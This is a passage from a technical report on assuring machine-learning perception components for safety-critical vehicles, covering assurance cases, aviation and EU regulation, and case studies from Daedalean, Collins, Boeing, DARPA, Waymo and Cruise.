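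The developers could test at airfields with solar farms or exclude those airfields from the domain. Exclusion is quicker, but someone would have to update the list of excluded airfields as owners build new solar farms. Stefani and colleagues read EASA's guidance as requiring evidence that no safety gaps exist within the domain, so the developers could not record the doubt and leave it unresolved.

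### How an assessor attacks the case

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want developers to look for defeaters while they build the case. An assessor then looks for any the developers missed. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, gaps can occur in the claims, the reasoning or the evidence.

Gaps in an assurance case are often in the link between the training data and the hazards. One hazard for the hypothetical aircraft is touching down too early on a runway whose landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the paving. The assessor would trace this hazard to the data requirements and check whether any of them calls for such runways. If none does, the detector may have learned nothing about the hazard even if the data meet every requirement. The assessor could also ask the developers to retrain the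 detector without these runways. If its error on them hardly changed, the developers would have no evidence that those examples had taught it anything.

In the stop-sign example, a detector can meet the stage 2 requirement and still fail stage 1. Average precision depends on both the share of real signs that the detector finds and the share of its reports that are correct. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without a false alarm, and never finds the other 10%, scores 0.90. That score passes stage 2, but the detector misses twice as many signs as stage 1 allows. Paterson and colleagues recognise the problem, since they require developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements.

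Evidence can also come from the wrong domain. The stop-sign pictures are from Germany, but the car is for British roads. The developers remove pictures of signs that Britain doesn't use, which meets their written data requirement. However, the remaining pictures show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on that side of the road. Mirroring the pictures would move the signs to the left but reverse their lettering. The fog test raises a similar question. The model meets its requirement up to 0.5 on an artificial scale, and the assessor needs to know what visibility in metres that represents.

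Then there is the question of how sure anyone can be of the whole argument. If an assessor were 95% confident in each of the six supporting claims, and the doubts were independent, confidence in all six together would be

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If the doubts never coincided, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. To reach 95%, the assessor would need more than 99% confidence in each part.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because the six figures measure different things. For verification, 95% is how often a bad detector would fail the test. For data, it would be an expert's confidence that the list of factors is complete. Two pieces of evidence for one claim also do not simply add up. A second test at the same 50 airfields, for example, would reduce the doubt due to chance but not the doubt about solar farms. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and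 Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose combining several extensions of conventional safety assurance, but expect them to only partly close such gaps.

### Whether to trust the system or the component

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a more basic objection in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They argue that, as systems contain more AI, engineers turn from assuring the "safe use of AI" to assuring "safe AI", when they should do the reverse. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they say an assessor should first ask what the system is. For the hypothetical detector, the system would include the monitor, the fallback, the pilot and the choice of airfields.

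Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on conventional safety engineering in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They hold that testing alone cannot give very high confidence in a critical component, so engineers must also understand it thoroughly. They consider this infeasible for machine learning. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the point to perception. An autonomous vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings to behave safely, but a learned component builds that model. On this view, nobody can assure the model's accuracy, so engineers should trust the learned component as little as possible and put simpler, well-understood safeguards around it.

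Evidence about the detector makes the monitor's task feasible. The hypothetical aircraft is allowed undetected wrong guidance at most once in 10 million landings. Without that evidence, the assurance case would have to allow for wrong guidance on every landing. The monitor could then miss only one error in 10 million instead of one in 1,000, and demonstrating that would take about 30 million caught errors instead of 3,000. The evidence also shows that the aircraft will usually be able to land, since a monitor can keep an aircraft with a useless detector safe only by sending it away.

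Safeguards for perception often rely on perception themselves, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept in their 2024 work, so developers still have to trust learned components to some extent. Paterson and colleagues insist that a component is safe only in the context of a particular system, and they want developers to combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. The critics are right that the main claim should be about landings and collisions, not the quality of a network. But the argument for that claim still needs a failure rate for the network, which can only come from evidence about the component.

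### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers two of EASA's AI levels: Level 1, which assists people, and Level 2, which cooperates with them and can act automatically under human oversight. The hypothetical detector would probably be Level 2, because it steers the aircraft through the autopilot while a pilot supervises.

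The proposal has no legal force yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual fields. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the task and lists the regulations the task may amend, including those on aircraft certification, maintenance, drones and pilot licences.

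Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper is guidance and is also still a draft. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026. It covers new techniques and Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The hypothetical aircraft would fall under Level 3 if it landed with nobody supervising.

Until the rules are ready, EASA handles applications case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it uses special conditions and certification review items, which set out extra requirements for a particular project and how the applicant will meet them. EASA initially planned to accept only components trained offline on labelled data, and none at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. Being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a learned component's assurance level.

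The FAA started from individual projects instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap is a strategy and imposes no duties on manufacturers. In it, the FAA favours existing certification methods wherever they work, and applications where a failure would do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits initial approvals to learned AI. If existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an issue paper, as the FAA and Collins Aerospace did for a cruise-altitude adviser.

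In meetings with industry, the FAA said it expects requirements and evidence for six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Most of these concern the finished component. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is worried about the emphasis on the development process in the industry's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

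That standard has still not been published. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the same entry in October. Supporting information and worked examples are not due until June 2027.

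According to the August 2025 draft, the first issue of ED-324 will cover only components that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to Level C, so a manufacturer could not use it for a detector that needed Level A. It also leaves out information security and human factors. Publication will not make the standard binding. DO-178C became the usual route to approval because the FAA and EASA both accepted it as a means of compliance, and they would have to do the same for ED-324.

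### Roads, industry and defence

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, manage data sets throughout their life cycle, and write an assurance argument. ISO publishes a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the complete autonomous product and requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address but does not prescribe specific tests or set a maximum failure rate. Manufacturers can therefore choose suitable evidence, but two companies can both follow UL 4600 and accept different risks.

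ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary, though a customer can require them in a contract. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. Following either document may help to persuade an authority, but it does not replace approval.

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469 on AI in general functional safety, which includes industrial machinery. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. The hypothetical detector would fall into the middle group at best. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements.

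The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It is binding within the ministry as internal policy and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It makes named senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their parts of the ministry. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it imposes no equivalent duty for them.

### The data duties in the EU AI Act

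Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them, state their assumptions, and look for gaps. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides for EASA, maps this last duty to an EASA objective on unfair bias. For the hypothetical detector, such a bias might come from collecting most of the data at large, well-kept airports.

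Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be protected against data poisoning and other attacks. The Act does not require providers to show which examples influenced the model's behaviour.

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts.

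Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Article 108 instead changes the EU's basic aviation law, so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for motor vehicles. The maker of the hypothetical aircraft would therefore have to follow the aviation rules that result from EASA's two proposals. No data duty for the detector would begin just because the postponed dates had arrived.

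| Text | State in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | None until the EU adopts it |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Guidance |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Strategy; issue papers cover individual projects |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | None yet; later a means of compliance if regulators accept it |
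| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Published in 2020 and later revised | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Information only |
| JSP 936 | Published in 2024 | Binding within the UK Ministry of Defence |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties postponed | Law, but reaches aircraft and cars through their own legislation |

### What survives retraining

All these texts leave the developer with a practical problem when the component is updated, because an approval covers a particular version. Under AMLAS, the team must repeat stage 6 for every update and sometimes return to an earlier stage. For example, doctors using a cancer-diagnosis system assured with AMLAS met a hazard that the original analysis had missed, which led the team to revisit stage 1.

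Suppose the developers of the runway detector add pictures from 20 new airfields and retrain the network. The aircraft, camera and operating conditions stay the same.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and the detector's share of the failure rate | Still valid |
| Checks on the old training data | Still valid, but the new pictures need the same checks |
| Proof that the autopilot keeps the aircraft near the centreline | Still valid as long as the detector's error stays within 1 metre |
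| Recordings of the test landings | Reusable if nobody used them to train or choose the new version |
| Measured failure rate | No longer valid as a measurement; may count as prior evidence |
| Robustness proofs, influence estimates and backdoor scans | Need repeating |
| The monitor's rate of missed errors | Needs checking, because the new detector may make different errors |

The recordings are the most valuable item because the developers can run the new network on 30,000 recorded landings without another flight. But if they retrained because the old detector failed on one of these landings, that landing is no longer an independent test. A replay also cannot show how the new detector's outputs would change the aircraft's path.

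Repeated attempts cause a further problem. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the developers trained ten such versions and tested each on new landings, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one in the application.

The same network can also need new evidence without being retrained. Under EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a change of computer or development environment requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. A purchased model is a worse problem if the supplier can change it without notice because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the owner then cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes. A buyer can avoid this by insisting on a fixed copy.

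### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers the clearest model for approving planned changes. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they will affect benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

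A plan for the hypothetical detector might permit training on more airfields of the kinds already in the domain. It would exclude a new camera, a different network design or landings in snow. For each update, it would set the tests and pass marks beforehand, limit the number of attempts and require new test landings. If each update needed 30,000 landings, the ten test aircraft would take 150 days to fly them, so the developers could release at most two updates a year.

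The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment if a change affects compliance or the intended purpose and the provider had not planned it in the original assessment. This rule is not among the requirements that Article 108 carries over into aviation. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for managing software updates. They must check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval and, if it does, return to the authority.

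European aviation rules already let approved design organisations make minor changes without asking EASA each time. Retraining a component that steers the aircraft would be hard to classify as minor, because the failure rate measured before retraining would no longer apply. A manufacturer that wanted regular updates would probably have to agree on a plan with the authority during the first certification and show that the monitor remains effective for every version the plan permits.

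## What complete attempts have achieved

None of the best-documented attempts to take a learned component from a requirement to a working vehicle has achieved certification for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Some did produce flight tests, proofs and usable tools. Driverless taxis have gone furthest into service, based mostly on a different kind of evidence.

### Daedalean's landing guidance

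The real system most similar to the hypothetical runway detector is the Visual Landing System of the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA and Daedalean studied it in the CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks) project, which published its report in March 2020. A second project, which ended in May 2021, studied a system that detects other aircraft. Daedalean flew the landing system in Florida in a separate project with the FAA.

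The first project's most lasting product was a development process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a W, because it adds a second descent and climb to the usual V. Developers go down from the requirements through data management to training, then up by testing the trained model. They go down again to install the model on the aircraft's computer, and up by verifying the installed version, checking independently that the team used the data correctly, and returning to the original requirements. The model needs a second round of verification because moving it to different hardware and software can change its behaviour.

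The landing system takes six pictures a second with a 12-megapixel camera. One network finds the runway, and conventional software tracks it from picture to picture. The system then crops each picture to the area around the runway, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to four more networks, each with about 2.25 million parameters, which measure the runway's shape.

These networks output six numbers, including the point where the runway's sides would meet if extended, instead of locating the runway's corners as the hypothetical detector does. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that trees can hide a corner and that a small error in locating one causes a large error in the calculated altitude. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the six numbers and the runway's width, which it takes from a database.

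The database matters because, in a single camera's image, a narrow runway can look the same as a wide one farther away. The calculated distance and height are proportional to the recorded width. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, an aircraft at 100 metres will appear to be at about 94. On one test approach, a slightly wrong width caused the system to underestimate distance and height, and no proof about the networks would have caught the error.

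The four networks have the same design and differ in their random starting parameters. Each outputs an estimate and a variance, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. The system combines them as follows:

total variance = average of the four variances + variance of the four estimates

Suppose four networks put the runway threshold at 40, 41, 42 and 45 pixels from a reference point, each with a variance of 4. The average estimate is 42 and the variance between the estimates is 3.5, so the total variance is 7.5. This gives a standard deviation of 2.7 pixels, compared with 2 for each network alone. On an unfamiliar picture the estimates should differ more, and the system is meant to withhold guidance if the total variance becomes too large. But all four networks could rely on the same shortcut, such as the grass, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept that developers have to justify the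 claim that such common failures are absent.

According to EASA, independent groups created the project's development and test sets, and nobody labelled the test set until the test phase, so the developers could not have tuned the networks to it. The developers also divided the pictures by runway as well as by landing, and trained repeatedly on different subsets to check that no small part of the data determined the result.

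The test flights took place on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182, with FAA staff on board. The aircraft made 18 approaches, some of them to two runways at Vero Beach that were not in the networks' training data. On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. The team's best reference was GPS, which it assigned an uncertainty of 10 metres. That would be too coarse to check the hypothetical detector, whose autopilot needs an error below 1 metre.

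The failures are more informative than the successes. On two approaches to one of the unseen runways, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was high, so it gave no guidance, which is the safe way to fail. In sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds because the prototype's computer could search the whole image only once every 1.4 seconds. At dusk, outside the system's operating limits, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system had not detected. While cruising between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

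Daedalean had switched off the detector of unfamiliar inputs for these flights because it was not finished, so nobody learned whether it would have rejected the river. Eighteen approaches are also too few to show that the failure rate is low. By the zero-failure rule, even eighteen approaches without a failure would rule out only rates above about 15%.

Balduzzi and colleagues say that the work was not a full certification exercise. The flights used uncertified graphics processors, and EASA notes that the reports did not explicitly capture complete requirements, which a real assessment would need. EASA nevertheless considered that the other objectives could be fully met and that the system needed no extra layer of protection. That judgment is reasonable for guidance on a display, which a pilot can compare with the view through the window, but it would be hard to defend for a system connected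 to an autopilot. Daedalean's initial aims were modest. According to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the study treated the system as optional safety equipment and a backup for a GPS outage.

### Collins Aerospace's bearing-life estimator

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose a much easier component for its own project with EASA. ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), whose report was published in April 2023, applied formal verification to a network that uses measurements recorded over time during flight to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error can cause a late or unnecessary repair but cannot directly change the aircraft's course.

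Collins also contributed networks of this kind to the annual verification competition. They have well under a million parameters. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property to prove about them:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
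- If-then properties: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range.

Monotonicity is the most interesting property because it expresses engineering knowledge, in this case that more vibration should never mean a longer remaining life. If the network estimates 100 hours for one set of measurements, a verifier can try to prove that raising the vibration by up to 20% never pushes the estimate above 100 hours. Any counterexample is an input that engineers can inspect.

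The monotonicity proof compares each estimate only with the original 100 hours, so it doesn't show that the estimate never rises as vibration increases. The estimate could fall to 60 hours at 10% more vibration, rise to 90 at 20%, and still satisfy the property. To rule this out, the engineers would have to compare every pair of inputs in the range, which means verifying two copies of the network together. The competition also picks the starting points at random from a test set, so its robustness and monotonicity proofs hold only around those points.

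EASA concluded that formal methods could support several of its objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and that statistical methods could help check data quality. It also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs, and passed the results on to its MLEAP project. The proofs do not show that the recorded bearings wore out in the same way as those now in service. To check this, Collins would have to compare the estimates with what mechanics find when they remove and inspect bearings.

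### Boeing's automatic taxiing

Boeing's project with EASA, which the EASA (2025) conference agenda calls BEACON, gives the learned component more authority. In the full concept, the system listens to taxi instructions on the radio, reads them back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it. It uses lidar to detect obstacles, and Boeing planned to add cameras to classify them. The flight crew confirms the route, monitors the system and can take over at any time.

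Boeing began with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers, including the pilots and air traffic control, that send commands and receive feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. During taxiing, for example, a command to move could be unsafe because the aircraft has no clearance to cross a runway, or because another aircraft has entered the taxiway since clearance was given. The method suits learned components because engineers can use it to find hazards that arise even when no part malfunctions.

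The system was hard to classify by authority. EASA's Level 2A leaves full authority with the crew, but the system reads the clearance back to the controller without asking the crew, which belongs to Level 2B. EASA classifies it as 2A, the closest match. That classification is defensible, but at either level a wrong readback could still mislead a controller about where the aircraft is going.

In May 2025, engineers tested the taxi system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Boeing (2025) reports that engineers in a trailer transcribed the controllers' instructions and sent them to the aircraft in digital form. The pilots confirmed the instructions, then either followed them by hand or let the system taxi. Boeing simulated airport traffic because the site had too little real traffic. The tests therefore did not assess speech recognition or how the sensors would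 perform around real aircraft and baggage trucks.

Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the aim as establishing the regulatory requirements for safety-related AI, which is sensible and more modest than seeking approval. EASA's description of the taxi system omits the size of its networks and the amount of training data, but EASA promised more detail in a later report.

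### The Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tried to develop assurance methods for a whole class of vehicles at once. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* sets the goal of "continual assurance", in which engineers assure the system provisionally during design, then keep monitoring and updating that assurance as the system and its surroundings change. After 18 months, the research teams tested their methods on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results.

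The aircraft team included Boeing, Collins Aerospace and the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley's toolkit, VerifAI, uses formal models of the surroundings to analyse how a system with learned perception behaves. A second method detects an abnormal input during operation and chooses a safe response. Using these methods, a small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it. When the researchers disturbed or covered the camera, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. Collins Aerospace also demonstrated a runtime monitor that intervened when a learned component had a simulated defect.

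For the ground vehicle, HRL Laboratories calculated the circumstances in which a network would be unsafe to use, then checked in simulation that they led to unsafe behaviour. It also built a learned component that classifies lidar points as "ground" or "not ground", and verified mathematical properties of that component. A Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, followed a planned path and avoided obstacles using this component. A proof was possible partly because whether a point lies on the ground is a question of geometry, unlike whether it belongs to a child or a bush.

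Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map. Learned components let it do in one mission what would usually have taken several, saving time and energy. Slides by Johnson, from the Vanderbilt team, describe the harder verification problem of proving that a network labels the parts of a sonar image consistently when the image changes slightly.

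DARPA's account gives no error rates or number of trials, so the demonstrations show that the methods can run on real vehicles but not how often they fail. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before deployment. The second phase was to make the methods scale, cover more hazards, cope better with changes in the surroundings and choose better responses.

Some of the same organisations later combined a proof with a monitor more convincingly. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a Boeing network that plans how to avoid another aircraft, while a conventional backup planner produces a second plan. Software from Collins predicts where both aircraft would go under each plan and selects one of the plans. The demonstrations included a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective.

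Researchers also analysed the collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a formal verifier. It proved that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found a case where the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Even if nobody can repair the network immediately, engineers can recreate that encounter and check that the software switches to the backup plan. Both properties would have been harder to state if the network's input were a camera image instead of the positions and movements of two aircraft.

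The programme's tools lasted longer than its demonstrations. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records that DARPA released them through an online platform for researchers and planned a second release through a Defense Department platform. The charts also list the neural network verification competition as one of the activities of the community the programme established. Vanderbilt's verifier, NNV, still competes and came fifth in 2026.

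### ANSR and CLARA

DARPA's later programmes rely less on neural networks because of the limits of verifying them. ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) combines learned components with symbolic reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from written rules. Cofer, outlining the Collins project in ANSR, criticises current machine learning for needing ever more data while often lacking assurance. The plan was to use contracts between components, verification during design and operation, and an assurance case that changes with the evidence. The project's intended applications included autonomous surveillance and reconnaissance.

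DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) aims to develop a general theory of such combinations. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, one group of contractors will develop methods whose results people can verify, and another will build a software library for composing those methods. The contractors must produce open-source software and show that training scales to large problems. Proposals were due by 10 April 2026, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

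The division of labour is attractive because rules are much easier to verify than learned parameters. Engineers could write the rule "do not land if anything is on the runway" into the hypothetical aircraft's program and prove that the program always obeys it. But the program would still rely on perception to detect what is on the runway. Symbolic reasoning can catch perception errors that contradict the system's other information, such as when a truck disappears between two pictures. How much both programmes improve safety probably depends on how often errors produce such contradictions.

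### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Driverless metro trains have run for decades on closed tracks, where barriers keep people away and the trains do not need to detect obstacles. Regional lines, however, have level crossings and open stretches. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, worked on how to argue that learned obstacle detection is safe enough for driverless regional trains.

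A train follows a fixed, known path, which is an advantage over road vehicles, but it takes much longer to stop. At 120 km/h, a train that decelerates at 0.8 m/s² needs almost 700 metres. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, an adult at that distance is about 10 pixels tall. Developers therefore need labelled images of distant people on tracks, which are rare in ordinary footage and dangerous to stage. Simulated images are the obvious substitute. Even a complete safety case from a research project would not amount to approval of a train, because approval depends on the particular design and line.

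### Driverless taxis

Road vehicles with large learned components already carry the public without a human driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and rely heavily on learned models to perceive other road users and predict what they will do.

Waymo published its approach to a safety case in 2023. The main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It sets acceptance criteria for a release and has people assess how credible the argument and evidence are. It published only the structure of the argument, so outsiders can criticise the method but cannot check whether a particular software version met the criteria.

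The statistical evidence is much more open. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The crash data came from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and the mileage came from Waymo. The human baseline came from crash records for the same areas and types of road.

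Waymo's cars differed most clearly from human drivers in collisions between vehicles at junctions. They had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused any injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

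This is strong evidence about injuries, though the company's own staff did the analysis. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national death rate human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. By September 2025 Waymo had recorded 127 million driverless miles, less than half of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even with no deaths. Their figure is also based on the national rate, and a fair baseline for city streets could be higher or lower.

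The figures also cover the whole service, including the maps, the choice of streets, the radar and the remote staff who advise the cars, so nobody can work out from them how often the learned perception was wrong. This hardly matters to a passenger, but it means that an engineer who wants to use the same network in another vehicle cannot rely on the crash record.

### How rare situations surface in service

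Waymo's recalls, which it carries out by updating software, show what its testing had missed:

| Recall | Cars | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole at low speed in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

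Trucks, poles and gates are common objects that a scenario catalogue would probably include, but it might not include a truck that faces one way and travels another. The cars that hit such a truck predicted its movement wrongly, so correct recognition alone would not have prevented the collisions.

The school bus incidents show a different weakness. American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving and that the car could not see the lights or the sign. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the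 software. Waymo announced the recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Waymo knew of no injuries from these cases, so they do not appear in the crash comparison. A fleet can have an excellent injury record while repeatedly breaking a rule meant to prevent a rare but terrible accident. Engineers who rely on service data therefore need to count violations and near misses as well as crashes. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations.

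The rule that a car must remain stopped while a school bus's red lights flash is easy to write down. It is hard to make the car recognise the lights from every angle, decide whether the bus is on the same road, and stay stopped after a long wait. Changing any of these behaviours can affect how the car treats other large vehicles with lights, so a test of the fix has to include ambulances, road works and ordinary buses as well as the recorded failures.

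Suppose the cars in one city illegally pass a stopped school bus 1.5 times a week on average. If an update changed nothing, two weeks without a violation would still happen about 5% of the time, so it would take at least two such weeks to show any improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth would take 20 weeks of school traffic without a violation. Replaying old recordings and driving past buses on a closed site are much quicker, and they can show that a fix fails. But the developers learn whether it works on the next unfamiliar street only in service, unless they keep a person behind the wheel in the meantime.

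A response designed to be safe can itself cause harm, as happened at Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. In October 2023 another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began its standard fallback, pulling over, which dragged her about 6 metres. The fallback's designers had assumed that the car would detect where a person was. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business in December 2024.

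### Proof, mileage and certification

The attempts line up quite neatly if one compares what the learned component takes in with what happens when it fails.

| Component | Main input | Effect of a failure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing-life estimator | Recorded measurements | Wrong maintenance decision | Proofs around chosen measurements |
| Boeing's collision-avoidance network | Positions and movements of aircraft | Collision, unless the backup plan takes over | A proof, a counterexample and demonstrations |
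| HRL's ground classifier | Lidar points | The vehicle could hit an obstacle | Proofs of mathematical properties and a vehicle demonstration |
| Daedalean's landing guidance | Camera pictures | Misleading display, which the pilot can ignore | 18 test approaches |
| Waymo's driving system | Cameras, lidar and radar | Death or injury | Crash rates over tens of millions of miles |

Formal proof was confined to components whose inputs engineers can define, and these tended to be small. Size was only one obstacle. Daedalean's networks have only a few million parameters each, fewer than some networks in the verification competition. But a proof about Daedalean's networks would have covered only small changes to particular images, and the dangerous errors involved a parallel runway and a river with bridges.

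Cofer concludes from this that learned components could enter aircraft soon in two ways. The first is in low-criticality functions, where engineers can treat the software as a black box and test it against its requirements. The second is in low-complexity functions, where a network with a few well-defined sensor inputs might support even Level A if the developers could rule out unintended behaviour through proofs or extremely dense testing. He expects neither route to help with complex vision at the highest levels. The second route is still a proposal, and the draft industry standard goes no higher than Level C.

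For large neural networks in road vehicles, mileage has partly replaced proof, but only after release. Waymo accumulated its 56.7 million driverless miles after it began running cars without anyone at the wheel, so the first release had to rest on simulation, closed-track tests, miles with human safety drivers and the company's own judgement. American law allows this because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, although some states also require permits for driverless operation. Learned components whose failure could kill people can therefore operate on the road without any regulator having certified them, whereas aviation authorities ask for the evidence beforehand.

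Aviation could collect some of that evidence through optional equipment. If 1,000 small aircraft carried a landing display like Daedalean's and each made 100 suitable landings a year, they would record 30,000 landings in less than four months. That would be enough to support the hypothetical detector's target, provided the software did not change and none of the guidance was wrong. The pilots would be flying, so an error would do little harm. The manufacturer would need a precise independent record of each aircraft's position, and the results would overstate the detector's performance if pilots chose easy airfields and good weather. As with replayed landings, the detector's errors would not have moved the aircraft, so using it to guide an autopilot would still require separate tests.
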